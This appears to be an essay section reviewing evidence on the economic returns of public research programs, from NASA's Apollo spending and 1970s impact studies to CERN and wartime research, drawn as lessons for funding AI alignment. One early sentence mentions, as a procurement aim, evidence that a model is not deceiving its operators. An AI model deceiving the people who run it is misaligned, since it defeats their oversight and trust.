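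Apollo's share of early demand for integrated circuits is hard to establish. NASA has said that the project had used some 60 percent of the world's available integrated circuits by 1963. But the Computer History Museum's *1962* puts Apollo's total use at 200,000 circuits, at $20 to $30 each. Even if Apollo bought all of them in 1962 and 1963, it spent at most $6 million, or 30 percent of the $20 million that manufacturers shipped in those two years. The museum also notes that the Minuteman missile program had overtaken Apollo as the largest buyer by 1965, so much of the benefit that people credit to the Moon program came from building missiles.

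Without either of them, computer makers would presumably still have come to integrated circuits in time. Hearing aids used the circuits by 1964. A fair estimate would credit the government only with the years it saved, not with the whole industry. The research firm Mathematica tried to do this for NASA in 1975 by estimating how much sooner the circuits came into commercial use because of the agency.

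This is good evidence that a demanding public buyer can improve a technology for everyone. It is weaker evidence for research grants, because the improvement came from government orders. The effect also depended on microchips having almost no other buyers in 1962. AI companies already have plenty of customers, so a government can't have the same effect on AI in general. It might have that effect on something private customers don't yet pay much for, such as strong evidence that a model isn't deceiving the people who run it. Rosenblatt's proposal to give preferential contracts to firms with the best alignment methods comes closer to this than the Alignment Project's grants do.

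### Two attempts at machine intelligence

In the 1980s Japan and the United States each ran a large public program to build intelligent computers. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982, promising machines that would reason from stored knowledge, understand ordinary speech and translate between languages. The project's engineers chose logic programming, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them, and designed computers with many processors to run such programs quickly.

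The project built the computers, along with an operating system and a programming language for them, but it did not achieve conversation or translation. By then, ordinary workstations had become so fast and cheap that few people wanted a special machine. Andrew Pollack reported in *The New York Times* in June 1992 that the government had spent more than $400 million without producing technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The ministry offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Defenders pointed to the researchers the project had trained.

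Fear of the Japanese project helped DARPA win support for its own, the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993. DARPA promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy a battle management system. It also expected the spinoffs to benefit American industry. The standard history, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), puts the cost at an extra $1 billion and concludes that the program never achieved machine intelligence but did produce significant advances in computing.

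The vehicle could follow a road near Denver, and it crossed a few hundred yards of open country at walking pace before DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s. Strategic Computing also funded work on parallel computers and speech recognition. Carnegie Mellon, whose researchers had worked on autonomous driving under the program, won DARPA's 2007 race for driverless cars in city traffic. It is unclear how much Strategic Computing contributed to that win or to today's driverless taxis.

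DARPA's favorite success story from this period is DART, a program that helped the military schedule transport during the buildup to the 1991 Gulf War. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig repeat DARPA's statement that this one application more than repaid 30 years of investment in AI. DART may have been very useful, but the military would have moved its troops without it, so the statement depends on a guess about how much slower or costlier that would have been.

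Both programs missed their main targets but left behind knowledge and trained people. The American program seems to have produced more that others could use, perhaps because DARPA spread its money over many teams and designs while Japan committed to one style of programming. Two cases are too few to be sure, but they count against promising a government that alignment research will deliver particular products by a particular date.

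### By-products that nobody promised

Public programs have nonetheless had enormous by-products. DARPA built the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet, so that researchers in different cities could share expensive computers, but they used it largely to send one another messages. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web in 1989 to help physicists keep track of their documents at CERN, which its member governments funded for particle physics. CERN gave the technology away in 1993.

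The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a slightly different case because its designers expected some outside use and included a civilian signal from the start. The Defense Department approved it in 1973, and Bradford Parkinson, who ran the program, gave his team two aims: to drop five bombs in the same hole, and to build a navigation set for less than $10,000. The designers did not use later applications such as food delivery or the timing of mobile phone networks to justify the program to Congress. In 2019 the research institute RTI International estimated that GPS had brought American users and companies $1.4 trillion in benefits by 2017. That estimate depends on what people would have used without GPS, which becomes harder to imagine the longer everyone relies on it.

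The Internet and GPS don't show how often public programs produce by-products this large. Suppose that one public program in 20 produces a by-product worth $50 billion and the others produce none. The average is then $2.5 billion per program. If only one program in 1,000 produces such a by-product, the average is $50 million. Even an accurate history of how the successful program produced its by-product would be the same in both cases, so it couldn't show which average was right. Rosenblatt's ten papers on useful alignment techniques have the same limitation, because he picked them to make his case.

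Estimating the average requires a sample chosen without knowing the outcomes, or a comparison between places that received the money and similar places that didn't. Kantor and Whalley made such a comparison for the space race. They found only limited evidence that the spending led to widespread growth (Florida State University, 2026), even though that spending paid for the Apollo computer's microchips.

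## Economic impact studies commissioned by the programs

Studies can avoid counting only the successful products by looking for a program's effect in national statistics. If space research makes the whole economy more productive, the gain should appear there, whichever companies it came through. In the 1970s, with the Moon landings over and its budget under pressure, NASA hired several consultants to look for this gain. Advocates turned the results into claims that each dollar spent on space returned $7, $14 or $23.

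### How Chase Econometrics got $23 billion

The highest figure came from Chase Econometric Associates, a forecasting firm. Evans (1976), in *The Economic Impact of NASA R&D Spending*, started by building a yearly measure of American technological progress. He took the growth in potential output, which is what the economy would produce at full employment, and subtracted the part that growth in labor and capital could explain:

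*technological progress = growth in potential output − (a × growth in labor) − ((1 − a) × growth in capital)*

Here *a* is labor's share of output. The remainder is a form of total factor productivity growth, which averaged about 0.9 percent a year from 1960 to 1974. Nobody can observe potential output, so the result depends on whose estimate one uses. For 1962, the President's Council of Economic Advisers' figures gave 1.5 percent, and the economist Edward Denison's gave 0.5 percent. Evans mainly used the Council's.

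Next he ran a regression, a calculation that weights several possible causes so that together they match a series as closely as possible. His four causes were NASA's research spending, all other research spending, shifts toward high-productivity industries, and how close factories were to full capacity. He measured both kinds of spending as shares of gross national product (GNP, a measure of output much like today's GDP). Because research takes time to affect productivity, he assumed that each year's spending began to affect productivity growth after two years, had its largest effect in the fifth and had no further effect after the seventh.

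NASA's spending had a weight of 0.426 and other research had 0.074, so a dollar of NASA research apparently raised productivity nearly six times as much as a dollar of other research. Evans thought this was plausible because the military keeps much of its research secret, companies guard their findings, and medical research mostly helps people who aren't in the labor force.

He then converted the weight into money. An extra $1 billion for NASA in a single year would eventually raise GNP permanently by $4.26 billion a year. That is a return of 43 percent a year, or 38 percent if the gains stop after the tenth year. If NASA received an extra $1 billion every year, the effects would accumulate. The first two columns below are Evans's figures, in billions of 1958 dollars, and the running totals are calculated from them.

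| Year | Extra GNP in that year | Total extra GNP so far | Total extra spending so far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 5 |
| 6 | 1.22 | 1.48 | 6 |
| 7 | 3.12 | 4.60 | 7 |
| 8 | 6.00 | 10.60 | 8 |
| 9 | 9.74 | 20.34 | 9 |
| 10 | 14.00 | 34.34 | 10 |

Finally, Evans put these gains into Chase's model of the American economy. In the model, higher productivity lowered prices, which raised real incomes and consumer spending. By 1984, the tenth year, the model's GNP was $23 billion higher than it would have been otherwise. About $21 billion of that came from higher productivity and the rest from the demand created by NASA's own spending. The regression alone had given $14 billion, so using the model increased the estimated productivity effect by half.

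Even if every step was right, the return over the decade is $8.30 per dollar, since Hertzfeld gives the total gain as $83 billion from an extra $10 billion of NASA spending. Counting only the productivity effect in the table, it is $3.40. The $23 billion is the gain in one year, after ten years of extra spending, so a return of $23 per dollar wrongly divides that gain by a single year's budget. The model has the gains continuing after 1984, so a longer period would give a higher ratio than $8.30.

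### Why the auditors were not convinced

Senator William Proxmire asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, to review Chase's study. GAO's *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977) called the study useful exploratory research but said Chase had not convincingly shown that the benefits were so large. It also noted that Chase had not tried to judge how well NASA did its main job of exploring space.

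One of their reasons was that Chase's equation was unstable, meaning that small changes in the method produced large changes in the answer. The detail Evans published shows this. NASA's weight was 0.283 when he started the data in 1957, 0.318 when he started in 1956, and 0.426 when he started in 1960. With the 1960 start and a delay of one year instead of two, it rose to 0.591. The permanent yearly gain from $1 billion of spending is ten times the weight, so the estimate ranges from $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion depending on these choices.

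Evans expected critics to call his results "too good" and answered with a long series of tests. He pointed out that he had chosen a two-year delay, which gave a lower figure than a one-year delay. He had also chosen to start in 1960 because NASA had spent little before then, and this gave a higher figure than any earlier start. Both choices are defensible, but Hertzfeld counted about 60 versions of the equation and found the reasons for preferring the final one poorly documented. Trying that many versions and keeping the best one tends to show an effect even where there isn't one.

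GAO also objected that the equations had too many variables, according to *NASA: Measuring the R&D Payoff*, a talk by NASA's own director of policy development (Kraemer, 1999). With only 15 yearly observations, each additional variable makes it easier to match the data by chance.

Pike also quotes GAO's objection that the results were "not crucial to deciding" NASA's budget, because defense procurement, energy research or a tax cut could have similar effects. That is certainly true of the $2 billion from extra government spending. It is less obvious for the $21 billion, because Evans claimed that NASA's research did far more for productivity than other research. For that figure, GAO's objection is convincing only to readers who already doubt the 0.426.

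### One rise and one fall

There is good reason to doubt Evans's result, because NASA's budget rose and fell only once in the period. Its research spending went from 0.07 percent of GNP in 1961 to 0.58 percent in 1966, then fell to 0.17 percent by 1974. After a delay of about five years, this rise and fall matches a burst of productivity growth from 1970 to 1972. Other changes in the economy at about the same time, such as the recovery from the 1970 recession, could also explain the burst. Evans allowed for how busy factories were but could not allow for every other change. The 15 yearly figures therefore amount to roughly one piece of evidence on whether NASA's spending raised productivity.

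The equation also gives NASA an implausible amount of credit. In 1970 technological progress by Evans's measure was 1.36 percent, and the equation attributed 2.25 points to NASA, with other influences pulling the total down. Taken literally, this result means American technology would have gone backward that year without the space program. Evans warned against this reading because the equation can't be used to predict what would happen if research spending were zero. The warning is fair, but estimating NASA's contribution requires imagining zero NASA spending.

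NASA's research is also very small compared with the economy. Hertzfeld puts it at about a quarter of one percent of GNP, which is less than the error in measuring GNP, and he considers the method too coarse to find its effect.

In 1980 NASA asked Chase to repeat the study with newer and longer data. The analysts found that some of the original variables did not measure what they were supposed to. After they made minor corrections, NASA's effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. There may still have been an effect that the method could not detect.

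To get more comparisons, the Bureau of Labor Statistics studied 52 industries separately. It found a positive effect of NASA research in 3 industries, no clear effect in 16 and a negative effect in 33. The bureau attributed the negative results to coincidences, such as a study period that began in a boom and ended in a slump. That is probably right, but a coincidence of timing could also have produced Chase's positive result.

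Some later evaluators gave up on such models. A National Academies committee on engineering research aboard the International Space Station found no satisfactory way to calculate the economic benefits, so it described them in words instead.

### Where the $7 came from

The Midwest Research Institute made the first national estimate of NASA's economic return in 1971. As Hertzfeld describes it, the institute began with the growth in American productivity that labor and capital could not explain. It subtracted estimates for education, health, the length of the workweek and a few other factors, and credited the rest to research. It then calculated the return on all American research, public and private, and assigned NASA a share in proportion to its spending. It estimated that the $29 billion NASA spent from 1959 to 1969 would return $207 billion by 1987, or about $7 for every dollar.

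The only thing the institute measured about NASA was its budget. The same calculation would have given $7 for any other research agency, regardless of the quality of its work. Pike criticizes the economic studies of NASA in general for assuming an average return and then presenting it as a finding. This criticism is fair to the Midwest study but not to Chase's, which tried to estimate NASA's effect separately.

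The firm Mathematica took a better approach when it tried to estimate how much sooner microchips came into use because of NASA. Its economists counted only the value of having an advance earlier. If an invention is worth $100 million a year and NASA brings it forward by two years, NASA gets credit for about $200 million rather than for everything the invention ever earns.

Mathematica's *Quantifying the Benefits to the National Economy from Secondary Applications* (1976) covers four technologies. For each one, the economists asked experts outside NASA how much time the agency had saved, and calculated a low, a high and a "probable" benefit. The probable benefits totaled about $7 billion, with $5,080 million from integrated circuits, $1,054 million from insulation for transporting very cold liquids, $701 million from a computer program that analyzes structures, and $111 million from gas turbines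 in power stations.

Almost three-quarters of the $7 billion comes from integrated circuits, so the estimate depends on the experts' guesses about one industry. It also assumes, as Mathematica stated openly, that nobody else would have done more research if NASA had done less. That is a lot to assume, because the Air Force was buying the same circuits for its missiles. Mathematica didn't subtract any costs either. Its economists said they had deliberately chosen four technologies with large expected benefits, and that nobody could infer NASA's total benefits from them. They still compared the $7 billion with NASA's yearly budget, which was less than half as large, and people remembered that comparison.

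A 1977 follow-up by the firm Mathtech produced more striking ratios for nine inventions, from 3 to 1 for research on how trains behave on the track to 340 to 1 for zinc-rich coatings. Mathtech counted the cost of passing each invention on to industry but not the cost of inventing it. Hertzfeld thought this was defensible because NASA would have paid for the inventions anyway as part of its missions. In that case, the ratios are evidence for funding NASA's technology transfer office but have no bearing on whether to fund the missions.

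### From the reports to the slogans

Advocates began using the figures immediately. Ruzic (1976), in *Spinoff 1976*, wrote for the National Space Institute, whose president was the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. His article appeared in April 1976, the same month as Chase's final report. He cited the $7 billion figure but left out Mathematica's warning about how it had chosen the cases. He also wrote that each new dollar invested annually would return $23 over ten years. Only the word "annually" indicates that this return requires investing a dollar in each of the ten years. Ruzic concluded that space exploration pays for itself.

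The $14 figure also comes from Chase. It is in the last row of the table above, and the economic model then enlarged it to $23. The two figures are stages of one calculation, but they can easily be mistaken for two studies that agree. *Astronomy* magazine was still printing the "$7" ratio from the Midwest study in 1991.

In 1999 Kraemer told a workshop that the claims of $7 to $14 in returns per dollar spent "did not survive close scrutiny." But the 2011 NASA paper that a NASA Watch reader found in 2016 still listed multipliers from 7 to 23.4, all from studies conducted between 1971 and 1997.

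### Counting the spending as the benefit

NASA's recent reports mostly use a different method. *A Nice NASA Economic Impact Report By / For Wonks* (Cowing, 2024) relays the main results for fiscal year 2023: NASA generated $75.6 billion in economic output, supported 304,803 jobs and brought in $9.5 billion in taxes. The program to send astronauts to the Moon and Mars accounted for $23.8 billion of the output. Total output was about three times NASA's budget of about $25 billion that year, but this ratio does not by itself show that each dollar spent returned three.

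Such totals come from an input-output model, which is a table of what each industry buys from the others. If NASA pays a company $100 for a valve, the company might buy $40 worth of steel to make it, and the steelmaker might buy $15 worth of coal. The model adds up these sales to get $155 of output, although the only finished product is the $100 valve. The steel counts once when the steelmaker sells it and again as part of the valve's price. The model can then add what all these companies' employees spend on rent and groceries.

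In its first step, the model counts the $100 taxpayers spent on the valve as $100 of output, so the cost is recorded as a benefit. The calculation does not depend on whether the valve works. If NASA had lost every rocket it launched in 2023, the model would have reported the same output and the same number of jobs.

An input-output model can give a better estimate if the analyst also takes the money out of other spending. In a part of Chase's 1976 report that advocates seldom mention, Evans modeled a shift of $1 billion from other federal programs to NASA, with total spending unchanged. Aircraft, missile and a few other manufacturers gained 28,000 jobs, other industries lost 7,000, and real GNP did not change in the first year.

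The input-output models in these reports can give a member of Congress a rough idea of which suppliers and states would suffer if NASA canceled a program. But they leave out the most important part of what the public gets from space research. NASA Watch's *NASA's Economic Impact Study Misses Much of NASA's Economic Impact* criticizes one such report for showing almost no benefit for some farming states, even though farmers there use satellite data. The model omits these farmers because they don't sell anything to NASA.

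Kraemer dismissed the studies of the 1970s but made the same mistake in a way that is harder to spot. NASA had let its contractors keep the patent rights to 1,716 inventions between 1976 and 1996. She divided research spending by the number of patents to get an average cost of $40 million each, treated this as each patent's value to the company that received it, and arrived at a total of $68.8 billion, or 64 percent of NASA's research budget. But the contractors received about 65 patents for every 100 that NASA kept, so valuing patents at their average cost was bound to produce about that share of the budget. If NASA had wasted half its money, each patent would have cost twice as much as necessary, and her estimate would have been the same.

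### The genome and its industry

The best-known recent estimate of the return on a research program is for the Human Genome Project, the public effort to sequence all human DNA. In 2011 the Battelle Memorial Institute, an American research organization, estimated that the project had produced $796 billion in economic output between 1988 and 2010. The US government had spent $3.8 billion on it, or $5.6 billion in 2010 prices, so Battelle reported a return of 141 to 1. The foundation of Life Technologies, a company that sold DNA sequencing equipment, sponsored the study. In his 2013 State of the Union address, President Obama told Congress that every dollar spent on the project had returned $140.

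Battelle's study of the Human Genome Project used an input-output model, so the project's own spending counts toward the benefits, as it does for NASA. But $5.6 billion of spending is too little to produce the $796 billion total this way. Most of the total comes from companies that work with genomic technology. Battelle included their activity in the model too, arguing that the project had enabled their industry.

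The project surely helped these companies a great deal, but they also relied on their investors' money, decades of earlier biology and other public grants. The genome would also have been sequenced without the project, since a private company, Celera, was racing to sequence it and published its own draft in 2001. Mathematica's approach would have credited the project with the years it saved and the value of making the data free to everyone. That could still be a very large sum, but it can't be calculated from Battelle's figure.

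When Battelle updated the study in 2013, it included the government's later spending on genomics and reported a return of 65 to 1. The ratio fell by more than half, even though total output had grown, because Battelle counted more of the costs. Battelle also described the project's effects on medicine, farming and forensic science, separately from the economic total and without calculating a ratio for them. These effects are much closer to what the public paid for than the sales of sequencing companies are.

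### What a more careful study looks like

Economists have done much better work on CERN. Massimo Florio, Stefano Forte and Emanuela Sirtori published *Forecasting the Socio-economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider* in 2016. CERN's collider, near Geneva, is the machine in which physicists found the Higgs boson. The economists treated all spending on it as a cost, and counted a benefit only when they could identify who gained. They expected costs of €13.5 billion and benefits of €16.4 billion from 1993 to 2025, in present values.

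| Who benefits | Benefit (€ billion) | How the study valued it |
|---|---:|---|
| Students and young researchers | 5.5 | Higher pay over their careers |
| Suppliers and software users | 5.3 | Extra profits, and savings from free software |
| Taxpayers who never use the results | 3.2 | What people said in a survey they would pay for the research |
| Visitors and media audiences | 2.1 | Mainly the time and money they spend |
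| Scientists | 0.3 | The cost of producing scientific papers |

The analysis counts only the additional profit that suppliers earned from sales to CERN, because the rest of the sales revenue paid for labor and materials that had other uses. It also excludes any future technology that might come from the physics, since nobody can predict it. It uses a range for each uncertain quantity, with values drawn at random many thousands of times. Benefits exceeded costs in about 90 percent of the draws.

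The expected net gain was €2.9 billion on costs of €13.5 billion, a benefit-cost ratio of about 1.2. That ratio is far more believable than 141.

The estimate is still open to challenge. The €3.2 billion from the survey is larger than the whole expected gain, so a reader who distrusts such surveys would conclude that the collider roughly broke even. People can easily name a generous sum when they won't have to pay it. The career benefits are also doubtful, because students who get to work at CERN are unusually able and might have earned high salaries anyway. And the 90 percent reflects uncertainty about the quantities in the model, but not the possibility that the model counts the wrong benefits.

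In a later study, Florio and Andrea Bastianin explicitly compared a planned upgrade to the collider with continuing to run the existing machine. They estimated that each additional Swiss franc spent on the upgrade would produce about 1.7 francs of additional benefit. Training young researchers was again the largest benefit. Hertzfeld reviews a 1978 study for the European Space Agency that had a similar result, based on interviews with contractors. About a third of the gains they reported came from having a more skilled workforce.

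Skilled people may be the most dependable by-product of a research program. In an alignment program, only the skills that researchers would not have acquired in other jobs would count as a benefit of the program.

### Signs of an inflated figure

It would be easy to produce a spectacular number for alignment research. Most chatbots depend on RLHF, which came partly from alignment researchers. A consultant could call the chatbot business an "alignment-enabled industry," run its sales through an input-output model and divide by a few million dollars of early grants. The answer would be in the thousands. A reader who met that figure in a press release, without the method, could still find grounds for suspicion:

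- The benefit is "output," "activity" or jobs "supported." These words usually mean that the analyst has added up spending.
- The figure would be the same if the research had failed. For an alignment program, this means it would be the same if the methods didn't make any model safer.
- The benefits cover a whole industry or a distant year, while the costs cover one program or one year.
- There is no date by which somebody else would have made the same advance.
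- The return is far above what private investors earn, and nobody explains why they left the opportunity alone.
- The result is a single number. An honest range for a research program will often include a loss.
- The original report has warnings that people leave out when they quote the figure, as Ruzic did with Mathematica's.

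## Natural experiments on mission programs

Chase Econometrics could study only one rise and one fall in NASA's budget. Comparing counties gives economists many more observations, because the space program spent heavily in some and very little in others. But NASA tried to hire the best firms, and those firms might have grown without its contracts. In a natural experiment, economists try to avoid this problem by using an accident of history or a quirk of the rules to compare funded cases with similar unfunded ones.

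### How CIA reports helped to measure NASA

Kantor and Whalley conducted the most detailed natural-experiment study of the space race, which they circulated as a working paper in 2023 and published in the *American Economic Review* in September 2025. In the mid-1960s NASA received more than 0.7 percent of US output, and its contractors employed 376,700 people in 1965, up from 30,500 in 1960.

Kantor and Whalley worried that NASA had chosen technologies in which American firms already led. Such firms were likely to prosper anyway, so a simple comparison would credit NASA with growth it did not cause. To identify the technologies that spaceflight requires without relying on NASA's choices, they used the CIA's declassified National Intelligence Estimates, which described Soviet space technology. Soviet engineers had chosen technologies that suited the mission and their own strengths rather than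 America's.

The economists measured how closely the scientific terms in these reports matched the text of US patents from before 1958. Patents on pop-up fins and orbital devices, for example, scored highly. They classed an industry in a county as space-capable if its patents scored above the median. The study relies on the fact that firms there happened to have the right skills before anyone knew there would be a race to the Moon.

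The comparison then involves two subtractions. Suppose aircraft and electronics makers grew by 60 percent in space-capable places and by 20 percent elsewhere, a gap of 40 points. Some of that gap might reflect general prosperity in the space-capable places. If industries with no connection to space also grew 5 points faster there, the estimated effect of the space race is 35 points. The real data come from ten manufacturing censuses between 1947 and 1992 and cover 19 industries in 86 urban counties. Kantor and Whalley treated transportation equipment and electronics as the space industries because these two received 89 percent of the contract money.

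Several checks support the design. The space-capable places were not pulling ahead before 1958, and afterward they received about $80 million more from NASA, at 1958 prices. Controlling for local education, the number of research scientists or the number of IBM mainframes hardly changed the results. Military spending is harder to account for. "Missiles" is one of the most common terms in the CIA reports, so the method also picks out places that were good at building missiles, and patent records from the period miss much military work. Kantor and Whalley controlled for local defense spending and defense-funded scientists in several ways, and the results changed little, but no adjustment could perfectly separate the space and military programs.

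### Larger firms, but not more productive ones

Kantor said in *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview about the published article, that the favored industries grew 35 to 50 percent relative to the others. That matches the working paper's space race estimates, which the table converts into percentages. Productivity here is output relative to the labor and capital used.

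| Effect on space industries in space-capable places | During the race (to 1972) | Afterward (1977–1992) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Value added | +42% | +46% |
| Employment | +52% | +43% |
| Capital | +36% | +75% |
| Productivity | −4% | −2% |

The productivity estimates are too close to zero to count as a decline. Given the usual margin of error, productivity could have risen by about 2 percent during the race and 4 percent afterward, but not by much more. NASA's first administrator, T. Keith Glennan, had contracted the work out partly because he expected it to invigorate the aerospace industry. The industry hired more people and bought more machines, but produced roughly as much with each worker and machine as before.

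Kantor and Whalley found little sign that other industries in the same counties benefited, as they should have if contractors' discoveries had spread to nearby firms. They also found little sign of gains in neighboring counties. The effect on value added was nearly the same in the 1980s as in the 1960s, though it should have grown if the technology took decades to spread.

Inventors in the space industries moved to the space-capable counties, and only about a tenth of the 6,000 scientists, engineers and administrators at NASA's new center in Houston came from the area. Kantor and Whalley tested whether growth in the favored counties came at the expense of the places they traded with, and found no clear net effect in either direction. They think the gain in orders roughly offset the loss of workers in those places.

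### A multiplier that fell from 1.6 to 0.3

The published article estimates a fiscal multiplier of about 0.3, meaning each dollar of NASA contracts was associated with only about 30 cents of extra output. According to Florida State University, where Kantor teaches, the usual multiplier for government spending is 0.6 to 0.8.

The 2023 working paper had reported a multiplier of about 1.6 both during and after the race. Kantor and Whalley called the economic effects "meaningful" in its original abstract but "only modest" in the abstract of the published version. Neither the published abstract nor the interview includes a reason for the change, and the working paper's listing now has the new wording with no note about the revision.

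Two steps in the working paper's arithmetic would have made the multiplier too high. One was scaling up the gain in value added to get a gain in total sales, which include the materials that factories bought from one another. American factories' sales were a little over twice their value added in 1967. Economists normally calculate a multiplier from value added, as they do GDP, so that the steel in a valve, for example, isn't counted twice.

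The other step is converting the estimate for NASA's spending, 1.24 on a roughly logarithmic scale, into a percentage. The working paper treated it as an increase of 124 percent, but it corresponds to about 246 percent, so the paper probably understated how much NASA had spent to get the result. The same conversion raises the gain in value added slightly, from 35 to 42 percent. With all of these corrections, the multiplier falls from 1.6 to about 0.45. This accounts for most of the drop to 0.3, but it is only a guess at what Kantor and Whalley changed, and percentages of this kind are unreliable when many places received nothing. Kantor and Whalley (2025) have made their data and programs public, so another economist could settle the matter.

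The change matters less for the spillover argument than it may seem. Even with a multiplier of 1.6, the authors concluded that NASA's contracts had raised output about as much as ordinary government spending, for which they cited a local multiplier of 1.8. Both versions report no gain in productivity. The change does undermine the working paper's estimate that the spending earned a social return of 77 percent a year. That estimate relied on the same output gains and compared them with NASA's spending alone. But if firms were no more productive, the extra output came from extra workers and machines, which could have produced something else.

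### What a comparison of counties can miss

The study covers only manufacturing, so it leaves out any benefits to farming, weather forecasting or telecommunications. It counts contracts with NASA's 100 largest contractors, but not the research at universities or at NASA's own laboratories, which was probably more basic. Universities accounted for only 1.7 percent of the people working for NASA in 1965, but they may have produced a larger share of the knowledge that others could use. The study also leaves out effects in other countries.

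A more serious limit is that the comparison detects only benefits that reach some places more than others. Suppose the space program made integrated circuits cheaper for every electronics firm in America. Firms in the comparison counties would gain as much as firms in the favored ones, so subtracting one group's gains from the other's would remove the whole benefit. One would expect published knowledge to spread this way. Kantor and Whalley also compared whole industries across the country, and found that the space industries became larger after Sputnik but not more productive. That comparison could in principle detect a national benefit to electronics, but it is much weaker because so much else was changing in electronics at the time.

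Their measure of productivity is also based on revenue. If a chipmaker learns to make twice as many circuits from the same silicon but then has to halve its price, its revenue stays the same and its customers get the gain. Integrated circuits became much cheaper in the 1960s, so customers may have gained a lot.

These limits could help explain why Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), who use national data, estimate returns of 140 to 210 percent on nondefense federal research as a whole. The space race study is strong evidence against the promise that a mission will make firms in the surrounding region more productive, but much weaker evidence about ideas that spread everywhere.

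The data also stop in 1992. *Old Space, New Space* (Gaetani and Whalley, 2026) finds that the largest surge in space patents came in the 1990s, when commercial demand for space technology was growing, and that established aerospace companies accounted for most of them. Knowledge from the Apollo years may have led to these inventions once there was a market for them, or the new market may have been enough by itself.

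### Wartime research in the United States

Research for the Second World War seems to have had a more lasting effect. From 1941 the Office of Scientific Research and Development, led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, spent more than $500 million on over 2,200 contracts with universities and companies. The contracts covered radar, the mass production of penicillin and many other urgent problems. The office closed soon after the war.

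Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, traced the patents that came out of these contracts. They compared technologies and counties that had received a lot of the money with those that had received little. The two groups had followed similar paths in the 1930s, but patenting in the heavily funded group rose sharply after the war and was still higher in 1970. The heavily funded counties also had more new high-technology firms and more jobs in those industries.

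Bush's office chose contractors for their ability to deliver quickly, and its largest was the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The places where these contractors worked might have done well after the war without the funding. They had grown at a similar rate to other places before the war, which makes this less likely, but the 1950s may still have suited them particularly well. They were also in a good position to win Cold War contracts, so the effect of the original money is hard to isolate. Some of the inventors who clustered near Boston would otherwise have been inventing somewhere else. Gross and Sampat found that American invention as a whole shifted toward the technologies the office had funded, but this doesn't necessarily mean that total invention increased.

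The war also created the first US national laboratories. The government put them in places such as Los Alamos for security and isolation, not because the local economy was promising, so their locations make a better natural experiment than Bush's choice of contractors. *Local Returns to Federal Innovation Investment* (Helper, Makan and Shoag, 2026) compares the counties that received laboratories with similar ones that didn't. In the laboratory counties, inventors outside the laboratories patented more, and incomes and education rose. Twenty years after a laboratory opened, each dollar of its budget was associated with more than five dollars of additional local economic activity.

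That number is very different from 0.3, but it isn't quite the same kind of multiplier. A laboratory that has operated for 20 years has attracted families, shops and a school system, and dividing all of that by the current budget leaves out the earlier spending. Helper and colleagues argue that the counties did become more productive. Wages for college-educated people who had already lived there rose by about 25 percent between 1940 and 1950. But a large new employer in a remote county would raise educated people's pay even if they learned nothing from it. More reassuringly, the former collaborators of scientists who left for the laboratories did not become noticeably less productive, although they were the people most likely to lose from the move.

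### Defense research and private spending

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen (2025) studied whether military research crowds out private research, using data on industries in OECD countries and on individual French firms. Governments often support industries that are already doing well or rescue struggling ones, and either practice would distort a simple comparison.

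The economists used the fact that military research budgets usually change for military reasons. When a country feels threatened and raises its defense research budget, aerospace gets a larger boost than textiles because it always receives a larger share. They predicted each industry's funding from the national budget and the industry's usual share of it, and used only this predicted funding to estimate the effect.

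A 10 percent increase in government-funded research led the industry to fund roughly 5 percent more research itself. This effect, called crowding in, also appeared among the French firms. The companies employed more research staff, so the money did not only raise the pay of existing staff. Private research in the same industry abroad also rose, an effect that Kantor and Whalley's method could not have detected for NASA.

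The effect on productivity was positive but small. If government raised defense research by 1 percent of an industry's output, a very large increase, the industry's productivity growth might rise from 1 percent a year to just under 1.1 percent. The estimates also depend on the assumption that defense budgets affect private research only through public research. But a country that feels threatened will probably buy more aircraft as well, and a company may do more research of its own in the hope of winning the order. Some of the estimated effect would then be due to expected sales.

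### Science cities after the Soviet Union

The Soviet government built towns for military and space research, closing some to outsiders and leaving others off maps. Helena Schweiger, Alexander Stepanov and Paolo Zacchia (2022), in *The Long-Run Effects of R&D Place-Based Policies*, matched 95 of these science cities in Russia with towns that had been similar when the government founded each city, and compared them in the twenty-first century.

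By then, the program's sponsor no longer existed and Russia had cut its research spending drastically, so any remaining advantage was less likely to be a direct effect of government money. The science cities still had better-educated people, produced more patents and were more productive than similar towns.

The evidence from Soviet science towns is also the hardest to turn into an argument for such a program. The matching relies on Soviet records, which may omit some of the planners' reasons for choosing a site. More importantly, the government filled these towns with scientists from elsewhere. Their children and students stayed, and educated towns tend to remain educated. Comparing towns can show that the policy moved talent to a place and kept it there, but not that it increased the total in Russia. The overall record of the Soviet economy also gives little support for devoting the best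 engineers to missiles and rockets.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they measure different outcomes. Patents, private research spending and the education of a town's residents can all rise without firms becoming more productive. The number of patents that NASA owned or funded rose from 21 in 1961 to 256 in 1969, and anyone judging the space race by that figure would have called it a great success for innovation. If Kantor and Whalley had studied the effect on private research budgets, as Moretti and his colleagues did, they might have found a more encouraging result.

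Some of the difference is probably real, and Kantor attributes it to the kind of work NASA paid for. In the American Economic Association interview, he says the engineers "cobbled together ideas that were already existing" and sped up their development without adding much fundamental knowledge. A 1972 survey of space scientists by Martin Robbins and colleagues also found that NASA's contributions to technology were mostly incremental. Kantor would expect larger spillovers from basic science.

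The wartime contracts fit poorly with a simple version of this explanation. Bush's office, like NASA, paid for applied research with a deadline, but the results included techniques that few people had mastered before, such as microwave radar, and these had uses far beyond the original weapon. Whether research is basic or applied may matter less than whether it produces a method that other people lacked.

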